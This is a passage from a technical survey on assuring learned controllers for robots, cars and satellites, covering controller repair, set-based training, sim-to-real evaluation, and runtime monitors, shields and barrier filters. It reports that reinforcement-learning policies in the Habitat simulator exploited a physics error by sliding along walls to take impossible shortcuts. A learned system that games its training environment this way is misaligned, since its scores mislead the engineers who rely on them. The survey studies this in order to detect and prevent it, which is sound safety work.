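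When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact boundary, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8 per cent of the commands. Retraining the same type of controller on the failures that a verifier found took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent of them. However, the car in front always drives at a constant speed in this task and can never brake, which makes a guarantee of safety for unlimited time much less impressive.

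Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers for spacecraft docking and considered a larger starting region than the contest did. They also required proof that the spacecraft stays safe until it docks, which took more than 850 steps, compared with 40 in the contest. ReachECO certified all three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, another needed changes to five cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. Before the repair, the third controller was safe in only 75.9 per cent of tests from the starting region.

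The contest supplies a particular neural network for its docking benchmark. Kresse and colleagues certified controllers of a different type that are much easier to analyse, so their result does not solve the benchmark, but it is encouraging for a developer who can still choose the type of controller.

In an example with a car driving among obstacles, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test drives, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The test drives almost never visited some of the repaired cells. The first proof may have failed because of a real danger too rare to appear in 1,000 drives, or because of its own approximations, in which case the repair changed harmless behaviour. Kresse and colleagues do not determine which.

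### Training policies that are easier to verify

Developers can train a policy so that a proof is more likely to succeed, instead of repairing the policy afterwards. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) considers sensor errors of up to ε in each reading. In set-based training, the program passes all observations within ε of the true one through the network as a single zonotope and computes an enclosure of all the resulting actions. Training then favours actions with a high expected reward and penalises large enclosures.

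The critic, which estimates future reward, can learn in the same way. If its set of estimates has centre c and width D, and the target value is y, its loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln D

where η sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the estimate accurate, and the second shrinks the set. A cheaper version of the method uses an ordinary critic and penalises only the policy's own output set.

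A smaller set of actions leads to a smaller reachable set at the next step, so less error accumulates. In the best case, Wendl and colleagues could verify policies trained this way for sensor errors nine times as large as those that policies from other training methods could tolerate, but the gain differed between tasks.

They also compared how long four tools needed to verify a standard and a set-based policy for the contest's navigation task:

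| Tool | Standard policy | Set-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

The benefit is therefore not limited to CORA, the program that Wendl and colleagues used for training.

The study also tested adversarial training, in which a policy learns from one harmful sensor error at a time. This made policies more resistant to the type of attack used in training but did not improve the performance the tools could guarantee. An evaluator should therefore not treat good results against a few attacks as a substitute for a proof.

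On a drone that moves only up and down, the most robust policy from set-based training climbed to its target height more slowly. The faster version of set-based training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, and the full version took four to five times as long. Neither version guarantees a safe policy, so the finished policy must still be proved safe.

### Scale, cameras and the plant model

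**Scale.** The largest plants in the contest have 12 state variables, and no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The successful proofs cover between 1 and 20 seconds of operation, and many cover only a small set of starting states. In the unicycle benchmark, for example, the vehicle starts within a square 0.05 units wide, about ten units from its goal. An evaluator would need very many such proofs to cover a realistic operational design domain.

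Complicated physics is also an obstacle to verification. Wendl and colleagues report that existing verification tools do not support the dynamics in MuJoCo, the simulator behind many reinforcement-learning benchmarks. They trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but could test it only with random noise and simulated attacks.

Controllers that take camera images are harder to verify. The contest's controllers receive at most 12 numbers, while a colour image of only 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168. To follow the closed loop, the tool also needs an equation that gives the image the camera would record in every state of the plant. The equation would have to account for shadows, rain and dirt on the lens, and none exists for an ordinary street.

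Evaluators often leave perception out of the proof. In the braking study by Tran and colleagues, a separate component detects the obstacle, but the verified model gives the controller the exact distance to the obstacle. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where the detector misses the obstacle or reports it 20 m too far away. An evaluator can add an assumed limit on the detector's error to the model, but then needs separate evidence for that limit.

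Evaluators can allow for differences between the plant model and the real machine by adding a bounded disturbance w, which makes the example plant x′ = 0.5x + w. If w is at most 0.1 in size, the set after one step is [0.4, 1.1], and the proof that x stays within the limit of 1.2 still succeeds. If w can be as large as 0.3, the set is [0.2, 1.3], and the proof fails. A larger bound makes the proof harder to obtain but more credible, because a small one may exclude some of the machine's real behavior.

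Measurements can help choose the allowance. Wendl and colleagues mention reachset conformance, a method that looks for a model whose reachable sets contain all behaviour recorded on the real system. If a recorded trajectory falls outside the predicted sets, the model is wrong and the proof does not apply to the machine. Agreement between the recordings and the model is weaker evidence, because the next measurement could still fall outside the sets.

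## From simulator to real hardware

A policy that passes every test in simulation may still fail on the physical machine, because no simulator reproduces the machine and its surroundings exactly. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in the two settings. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) measure it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the average total reward that policy π earns in each setting. They treat errors in the simulator separately. A crude simulator can still predict a policy's real-world reward well if the policy never depends on what the simulator gets wrong, but even a small error can make the prediction very inaccurate if the policy depends on it. Comparing averages can hide differences in behaviour. For example, a car that crashes only in rain in simulation, but only in fog on real roads, may have the same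 average reward in both settings.

### Where simulators differ from reality

Contact between objects is among the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and surfaces switch between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators usually reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction law, so an object that a robot hand grips firmly in simulation may slip out of the real hand.

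Real actuators also respond late and imprecisely. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with a robot hand, lists play in the gears, non-linear motors and response delays. Aljalbout and colleagues also point to the battery, which simulators rarely model. Its voltage drops under load and with age, so the motors may deliver too little torque during a rapid manoeuvre. A simulator can also give the policy exact positions, whereas a real camera has calibration errors and is affected by lighting.

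Wear and human behavior are difficult to simulate even after careful measurement. A simulator that matched a new robot gradually becomes less accurate as the robot's joints loosen and its materials fatigue. Simulated people usually follow fixed patterns or react in simple ways. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy may learn to drive straight at them.

### Policies that exploit simulator errors

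Training favours any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) describe a case in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. In Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot stops when its bumper touches something. The policies learned to take shortcuts by pushing into walls. Habitat measured each step as a straight line, so some recorded routes passed through walls and were shorter than any possible route.

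The team trained nine policies with reinforcement learning, using different sensors and simulator settings. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 m room into Habitat and ran each policy 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the scanned copy, for 810 runs in all. A person supervised the real robot, and to protect it, a run ended after 40 collisions. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates in the real room varied widely.

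Some simulator errors make a task harder and others make it easier, but they do not average out, because training favors policies that exploit the errors that make it easier. An evaluator should therefore expect a policy to score too high in the simulator it was trained in, and should test it in a second, independently built simulator where possible.

### Domain randomisation

Developers often use domain randomisation to make a policy less dependent on one version of the simulator. Each training episode has new values for parameters such as mass, friction or sensor noise. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to turn a small satellite. They varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent about each axis, and added sensor noise 20 per cent stronger than they had measured in a vacuum chamber.

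A policy trained on a range of conditions may still fail in parts of that range. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) used domain randomisation to train four reinforcement-learning policies for a pole balanced on a cart and four for a drone. In simulation, the policies broke safety constraints in 2.6 to 20 per cent of the cart's scenarios and 5 to 54 per cent of the drone's. This training maximises average reward over the range, so the policy may perform poorly at the extremes.

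The benefits of randomisation are also easy to overestimate. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. A policy trained on gradually harder tasks and varying masses succeeded in 92 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 10 per cent for one trained without either. The mass did not vary in these tests, so most of the improvement probably came from learning the task in stages.

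Randomisation gives no direct evidence about effects that developers leave out of it. For example, the vehicle's distance from its line follows x₊ = 1.2x + u, with the control law u = −0.7x. If the steering has b times its normal strength, the loop becomes x₊ = (1.2 − 0.7b)x, and the error shrinks at every step for any b from 0.5 to 1.5. A developer who randomised the steering strength over this range would see no failures. Yet if the measurement reaches the controller two steps late, the vehicle swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 6 per cent per step.

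An unmodelled effect does not always cause a failure. The satellite's reaction wheels, which turn it by spinning in the opposite direction, did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. Djebko and colleagues had not included this fault in training, but the policy coped with it.

### Validating the simulator

The most direct check is to start the simulated and real machines in the same state and compare their trajectories. Running the policy in both shows how well the simulator predicts the closed loop, but feedback can hide errors in the plant model. In the vehicle example without the delay, an initial difference of 10 cm between simulator and reality shrinks to 0.1 mm after ten steps because the controller keeps correcting it. Replaying the same recorded steering commands in both is a stricter test of the physics, and in this example the difference grows to 62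 cm.

A conformance measure bounds how much two descriptions of a plant can differ. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) compares a simple model with a noisier system. It computes a function γ(x, u) such that, with a stated confidence, the system's average next state lies within γ(x, u) of the model's prediction for every state x and command u. A bound that varies with state and command is more useful than a single bound, since a drone model may be accurate in hover but poor near the ground. An evaluator could use γ as the disturbance bound in a reachability proof, but would have to account for noise separately because γ bounds only the average.

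**Scores across several policies.** Developers also want to know whether the policy that does better in simulation also does better in reality. They run several policies in both settings and compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the real scores plotted against the simulated ones lie exactly on a rising straight line. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that this correlation can be unstable when the policies' real success rates are similar. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the evaluator finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real score among these pairs. The metric is the average of these values over all policies, and zero means that the simulator ranked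 every pair correctly.

In the study by Kadian and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. It rose to 0.844 when they stopped the simulated robot from sliding. The improvement is probably overstated, because they chose the best of 22 simulator settings using the same nine policies from which they calculated the correlation. With so few policies, the 95 per cent interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Even in the best setting, the simulator misranked five of the 36 pairs of policies on a score that also counts path length.

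A high correlation also does not mean that the simulated failure rates are right. Suppose a customer accepts only policies that fail in at most 5 per cent of episodes, and four policies have these rates:

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% |
| B | 2% | 9% |
| C | 3% | 12% |
| D | 4% | 15% |

The simulator ranks all four policies correctly. The correlation is exactly 1, since the real rate is always three times the simulated rate plus three points, and the mean maximum rank violation is 0. Yet all four pass in simulation, and none should pass in reality. The simulator is good enough for choosing A over D, but not for accepting A. Multiplying the simulated rates by three and adding three points would correct these four results, but a fifth policy that exploits a new simulator error might not fit the same formula.

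In published results, simulators have both underestimated and overestimated how well policies perform on real robots. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real results for robot-arm policies in two tasks, with no ranking errors, although the simulated success rates were too low. The policies in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. An evaluator may reject a good policy if simulated scores are too low, or approve a dangerous one if they are too high. The policies in both papers learned by imitating demonstrations, so training had not searched for behaviour that exploits the simulator. Reinforcement learning in a simulator may find such behaviour, so correlations could be lower for policies trained that way.

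### The stages of testing

Developers usually move from simulation to hardware in stages, so that they find most faults where a failure is cheap:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Failures in rare and dangerous scenarios, over thousands of runs | Anything missing from the simulator |
| Hardware in the loop: the real control computer, connected to a simulated plant | Late commands, rounding errors, wrong units, faulty connections | The real physics of the plant |
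| Restricted trials: the real machine at low speed, in a cage or under strict limits | Friction, delay, vibration and sensor faults | Full speed, rare events, the public |
| Wider operation | Wear, human behaviour, conditions that nobody listed | Failures too rare to appear in the hours of operation so far |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) covers the first two stages. The developers ran each of nine controllers 10,000 times in simulation under abnormal conditions. They then tested manoeuvres on representative flight hardware connected to a real-time simulation of the satellite's motion, both with all wheels working and with one failed. The hardware test can show that the policy runs correctly on the flight computer, but neither stage would reveal a wrong assumption about the satellite's motion.

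Unexpected behavior at a late stage of testing is a reason to return to an earlier stage. Djebko and colleagues found the unresponsive wheels in orbit but chose not to add the fault to the simulator, because they wanted to show that the policy could adapt without further training. For a safety evaluation, adding it would be better, since evaluators could then use thousands of runs to check whether some combination of delay and initial rotation makes the satellite spin too fast.

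### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Real trials are slow but unbiased, and simulated trials are cheap but possibly wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combine them in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, requires some scenarios that the team runs both in simulation and on the robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is

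real success rate ≈ (average simulated score) + (average of real minus simulated score in the paired trials)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenarios. In 60 further scenarios, run both in simulation and on the robot, it succeeds 55 times in simulation and 48 times on the robot. The robot's success rate is 11.7 percentage points lower, and subtracting this difference from 90 per cent gives an estimated real-world success rate of 78.3 per cent. This correction accounts for the simulator's bias whatever its cause, provided that the team draws all scenarios at random from the same population. SureSim then calculates a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

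The method only helps if simulated scores track real scores well from trial to trial. With enough simulations, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the differences between paired real and simulated scores, so these differences must vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. The correlation must hold across the trials of one policy, which a high correlation across several policies does not guarantee. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the ideal simulator for the method is wrong by the same amount every time, so it need not be accurate.

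Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that picked up and placed objects, with 60 paired trials in each experiment. Each real trial averaged the results of five placements of an object, so an experiment required 300 runs of the robot. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated that reaching the same width with real trials alone would have taken over 25 per cent more effort. For the other policy, the correlation was 0.59 in one set of starting positions, and the method saved over 20 per cent of the real trials. In another set, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

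The calculation does not depend on how a policy was trained, although both policies here learned from demonstrations. The more serious limit for safety is that extra simulations give no information about failures that never occur in the simulator. Even if all 60 real trials succeed, such failures could still occur in almost 5 per cent of real scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence, however many simulations the evaluator adds.

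*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) describes a way to approve a new policy without first running it on hardware. The method uses recordings of an older, safe policy on the real system. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. A poor simulator may increase the number of recordings needed, but does not weaken the safety guarantee. The method also divides the allowed error among all future updates, for example 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on, so the total stays below 5 per cent. This removes the advantage of submitting version after version until one passes. However, the recordings contain no evidence about actions that the old policy never takes, so the method suits gradual changes better than an entirely new way of driving or flying.

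### A satellite controller in orbit

Djebko and colleagues tested their policy on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, in late 2025. They first tested an earlier version during radio contact, which lasted at most 12 minutes per pass. Later tests ran without supervision for up to 15 minutes. A separate program would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit. Switching it off was safe because the satellite's solar panels collect enough power even when it tumbles. The team first limited the wheels to 1,000 revolutions per minute on two axes and 500 on the third, then raised the limits to 1,500 and 700.

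The final policy performed two series of turns, which the team repeated in simulation from the same starting conditions. The team also ran the satellite's existing controller, which reacts to the pointing error and the speed of rotation. A turn counted as settled once the pointing error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for 15 seconds.

| | Repeated turns | Varied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, learned policy | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
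| Settled, existing controller | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Learned policy's average settling time in simulation | 34 s | 50 s |
| Learned policy's average settling time in orbit | 66 s | 87 s |

The policy reached its target every time but took nearly twice as long as in simulation. Final pointing error, the measure that Djebko and colleagues emphasise, does not capture this delay. The comparison with the existing controller is weak evidence that learning is better, because that controller's designers needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees for the most demanding task.

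Even if the turns were independent, thirteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The test could not establish where the satellite actually pointed, because the satellite had no accurate external reference. It calculated its orientation by adding gyroscope readings to a starting value that the operators supplied. A slow drift in the gyroscope could therefore turn the satellite away from its target while the calculated error stayed near zero. The flights also did not test the safety program's response to a dangerous policy, because no limit was exceeded.

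### A free-flying robot on the space station

Stewart and colleagues tested their Astrobee policy in more stages. They started in its training simulator, with 10,000 randomly generated tasks and ten random seeds, then used NASA's simulator, which runs the robot's real control software. Next they floated an Astrobee on a cushion of air above a granite table, with and without a robot arm attached. The robot could only move in a plane and rotate about one axis, so these tests could reveal problems with the fans or the added mass, but not errors in the other three degrees of freedom.

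On the station, the policy undocked Astrobee, rotated it, moved it and docked it again. A manoeuvre succeeded if the robot finished within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target. During undocking, Astrobee stopped short of the intended 0.5 m but within this tolerance.

The policy had failed in 8 per cent of runs in the training simulator. Four manoeuvres in flight were too few to check that rate, because all four would succeed 72 per cent of the time even if it were right. Stewart and colleagues did not have time to fly the other two policies they had trained. They believe their simulation results for these would also have held on the station, but one successful policy is little evidence for that.

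### A statistically verified policy on a cart and a drone

The August 2026 study by Curcio and colleagues tries to establish before deployment whether a policy is ready for hardware. It extends SMC-ES, the method that alternates between training and random testing. The extended method trains the network by making random changes to its weights and moving them towards the changes that score well, rather than by standard reinforcement learning. Once a policy passes the test for one region of starting states, the method enlarges the region and trains again. For the final region, it guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that the policy breaks a safety constraint or misses its performance target in at most 1 per cent of simulated scenarios.

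On the cart, the final region was 6 times as large as the region proved safe for a simple linear controller. On the drone, it was 224 times as large. The region grew by an average of about 57 per cent along each dimension in both cases, but the drone's total is much larger because it has twelve state variables and the cart has only four.

Curcio and colleagues then tested three controllers on hardware: the linear one, a policy trained without noise, and one trained with noise in its observations and actions. The cart started 0.1, 0.2 or 0.28 m from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing on it. The drone flew between waypoints in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 m cage while cameras tracked its position. The policy trained with noise brought the cart to rest in under two seconds in every reported case and gave the drone its smoothest flight. The linear controller failed to complete the drone's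 course in the wind.

The study does not state how many times the team repeated each hardware trial, and one result suggests that results varied a lot between runs. From 0.28 m, the linear controller took 19 seconds to settle the cart in still air but only 2.4 seconds with the fan on, and the fan is unlikely to have helped that much.

These trials could not confirm the 1 per cent limit on real hardware. Doing so at the same confidence would take 459 trials without a failure. The wind was also outside the conditions that the guarantee covers, so the policies' success there is encouraging but does not test the guarantee. The team did not run hardware trials of the reinforcement-learning policies that failed verification, so nobody knows whether the simulated test would have predicted their real behaviour.

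The best evidence on that question comes from policies that the team saved after the first training stage, which had passed the same statistical test for the smaller starting region. The one trained without noise failed to balance the pole, and neither of the two drone policies completed its course in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator. The course may have taken the drone outside the smaller region, where the guarantee did not apply. If it did not, a guarantee from one simulator failed to hold even in another simulator.

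## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

Tests and proofs cover only the conditions that evaluators tried or modelled, and a deployed controller may encounter others. Engineers therefore often add safeguards that operate while the plant is running. A runtime monitor checks the system and signals when its safety conditions may no longer hold. A simpler, separately assured fallback controller then takes over from the learned one.

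### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, has four parts: the learned controller, the monitor, the fallback controller, and a switch that connects one of the two controllers to the actuators. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Lui Sha, one of the paper's authors. The fallback controller does not need to be able to do the learned controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as fundamental. For example, the delivery vehicle's policy has to find a way past eight unsafe zones, but its fallback might only have to stop.

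Bansal and colleagues prove that every action their system carries out meets its safety constraints, whatever the learned component proposes. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The system starts in a state from which the fallback has a safe action, and that action always leads to another such state.
- The safety software is running under the conditions for which its designers built it.

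None of these assumptions depends on the network's weights, so the proof still holds after retraining, unlike a failure rate measured on the old policy. The evaluator still has to justify them, but they concern the plant, the sensors and a simple controller, which are usually easier to analyse than a neural network.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) added a monitor and a linear fallback controller to a neural network that uses a motor to keep a pendulum upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computes xᵀPx, where x contains the system's two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix chosen so that the fallback should be able to recover from any state with a value below 1. If the value reaches 1, the fallback takes over. The network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between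 the two controllers. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability and the fallback recovered it.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor checks only the present state, so one bad command could move the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Preventing this would require predicting the next state. They left this out because the computer had little time to spare, the estimated region of recoverable states was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Those reasons are acceptable for a laboratory pendulum but would be weak for a car.

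### When the switch has to act

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's signal and the start of braking, the car covers another 0.2 × 20 = 4 m. The monitor must therefore signal before the distance falls below 44 m. If it signals at 43 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

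The 44 m figure assumes the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. But the learned controller still controls the car then, and it may be the cause of the danger. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, the car needs about 46.5 m to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second can add up to another 2 m. A wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s² raises the original 44 m to 54 m. If the fallback were a human driver who took two seconds to react, the distance would be 80 m.

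The sensors must also detect the obstacle in time. Bansal and colleagues extend an earlier design whose safety layer has its own lidar-based detector, separate from the learned one. This detector is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, for example, detection at 44 m is certain only for obstacles at least 0.54 m tall. An obstacle 0.3 m tall is certain to be detected only from 20 m, so the car's speed would have to stay below about 13 m/s to guarantee that it could stop in time.

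### Shielding

A Simplex switch usually hands control to a fallback controller for a while, whereas a shield checks each action and replaces it only if a model of the plant marks it as unsafe. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) traces shielding back to Simplex. Classical shielding uses a simplified model that contains only the behaviour relevant to safety.

The same car is now 60 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s and choosing one action per second. This example ignores the delay. If the car holds its speed for one second, it will be 40 m away and can just stop in time, so the shield allows this. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it will be 39 m away at 22 m/s and need 48.4 m to stop. The shield blocks this action, even though the collision would happen well after the second in which the car accelerates.

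If outcomes are partly random, the shield can limit the probability of a violation instead. Goodall and Belardinelli allow an action if the fallback, taking over from the next step, would keep the probability of a later violation small enough. They divide the total permitted risk among the steps, so a limit of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps could become 0.001 per cent for each step.

### The control-barrier filter

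A shield replaces a bad action, whereas a control-barrier filter changes it as little as possible. The filter uses a barrier function, like those in formal verification, to limit how fast the system may approach danger. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write the problem for a moving robot as

minimise ½‖v − v_policy‖² subject to ∇h(q)ᵀv ≥ −αh(q)

- q is the robot's position.
- v_policy is the velocity that the policy requests, and v is the velocity that the filter sends to the robot. The first expression keeps the two as close as possible.
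- h(q) is the barrier function, here the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. It is negative if they overlap.
- ∇h(q)ᵀv is the rate at which h changes when the robot moves with velocity v.
- α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. A smaller α makes it slow down earlier.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a pillar straight ahead, α is 1 per second, and the policy requests 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s sideways. The filter limits the forward speed to αh = 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 0.4 m/s. With one constraint, a short formula gives the filtered velocity, so the robot does not need to run an optimiser at every step.

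This version assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly. For the car, α = 1 would allow 20 m/s at a distance of 20 m, although the car needs 40 m to stop. To follow the limit v = αh, the car has to brake at αv, which is 20 m/s² at that speed. Its brakes can slow it at only 5 m/s², so α can be at most 0.25, and the filter then begins to slow the car at 80 m, twice its stopping distance. A designer can let the car start slowing later by including the braking limit in the barrier function.

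### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A shield or barrier filter needs a definition of danger. Some monitors look instead for inputs unlike those in training, because the policy's behaviour there is unknown. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies to a robot's camera images and position:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

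Here x is the new observation, μ is the mean of the training observations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together.

Suppose a motor's speed and current have a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance from the training mean is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If speed is two standard deviations above average and current is two below, the distance is 8.9. Separate limits on speed and current would treat the two cases alike. The distance works best when the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) computes it on a learned summary of the observations and uses the result to choose between a reinforcement-learning controller and another controller.

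An input's unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate whether it is dangerous. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, therefore asked whether unfamiliar inputs are detected early enough to prevent harm. Their simulated robot arm moved a box to its goal in 99 of 100 normal episodes, with no dangerous drops. They then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge or set it moving. In 500 such episodes, the arm dropped the object dangerously 198 times.

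Haider and colleagues compared three detectors, though not the Mahalanobis distance. All three averaged about 0.9 on the usual score, AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random abnormal time step as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then replayed the episodes to find the last moment at which holding the arm still would have prevented the drop. The detectors raised an alarm before that moment for only 52 to 65 per cent of preventable drops on average, with false-alarm rates of 81 to 85 per cent.

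Holding still could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops. By these figures, the best detector would have warned in time for about 105, roughly half of all drops. The detectors would have prevented some harm, but far less than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.9. The false-alarm rates seem to come from the altered episodes, where the object was unusual but intervening was unnecessary or useless, so they are a poor guide to false alarms in normal use.

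*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine types of fault. The table gives averages for three of the detectors. A delay of 334 steps, the maximum, means that the detector never raised an alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of abnormal steps | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
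| Statistics over a moving time window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Error of a learned model's predictions | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |

The detector with the highest AUROC was also the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score seen on normal validation data. Performance also depended heavily on the type of fault. The moving-window detector detected sensor noise almost perfectly and within one step on average. No detector achieved an AUROC above 0.70 on delayed observations, although a delay of two steps was enough to destabilise the simple vehicle with randomised steering. The best AUROC for a fault that affected only the main engine was 0.64.

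Mittag and colleagues present the experiment, which used one task and 20 episodes per fault, as a demonstration of their benchmark. They measured detection rather than crash prevention, so the newer results do not overturn those of Haider and colleagues. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) pursue detection with statistical guarantees in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, but even a guaranteed alarm can prevent a crash only if there is time to act and the fallback works.

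### Training with a filter and running without it

Yang and colleagues use the barrier filter mainly during training. It corrects unsafe actions the policy proposes, and a penalty in the reward discourages proposals that need correction. The trained policy then runs without the filter.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the success rate in 1,000 random layouts:

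| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Adding the filter to the penalty made little difference to the policy once the filter was off, since the gap between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement. The combined method then scored 91.7 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone.

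Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command would have taken it into them, and it climbed 0.3 m steps that a policy trained without CBF-RL could not. They argue that noisy state estimates make a filter hard to use on hardware. This is a fair concern, but an unfiltered policy relies on the same noisy sensors. Computing time, the other common objection to filters, matters less here because their filter is a short formula.

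Removing the filter raised the failure rate in the simple task from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. While the filter is running, an evaluator can argue that it passes only those requests from the policy that satisfy the barrier condition. Once it is removed, nothing enforces the condition, so the evaluator has to establish the policy's safety through trials or a proof about the network. The hardware demonstrations give no failure rate that could serve as this evidence.

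The lost guarantee was limited in any case, since it applies to a simplified model in which the robot is a point with a velocity, or a foot moving relative to the body, and does not cover falls or slipping. A filter in operation also lets operators add new limits without retraining. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) take this approach in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, enforcing constraints in real time, including those that users specify after training.

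### Evaluating the protection itself

A monitor and fallback controller need their own tests, which can be harsher than normal operation. Their safety guarantee is supposed to hold for any policy, so an evaluator can replace the learned policy with a program that tries to cause a collision. A falsifier can also search for the commands that come closest to defeating the protection. Waiting for a real emergency may produce no evidence of whether the protection works, as happened with one satellite whose safety program never had to intervene.

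**Missed alarms.** An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to prevent harm should count as missed. The evaluator can find the latest time for a useful alarm by rerunning each dangerous episode, starting the fallback earlier each time until it prevents the harm, as Haider and colleagues did.

Even a low false-alarm rate per time step can affect many episodes. If a monitor gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of steps, independently, 39 per cent of 50-step episodes will contain at least one. Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous, for instance when a car makes an emergency stop on a motorway. The earlier design behind Synergistic Simplex could respond only with a full stop. Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary interventions by first sending the violated constraints back to the learned component and requesting a new action. The fallback acts only if the new action also fails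 the check.

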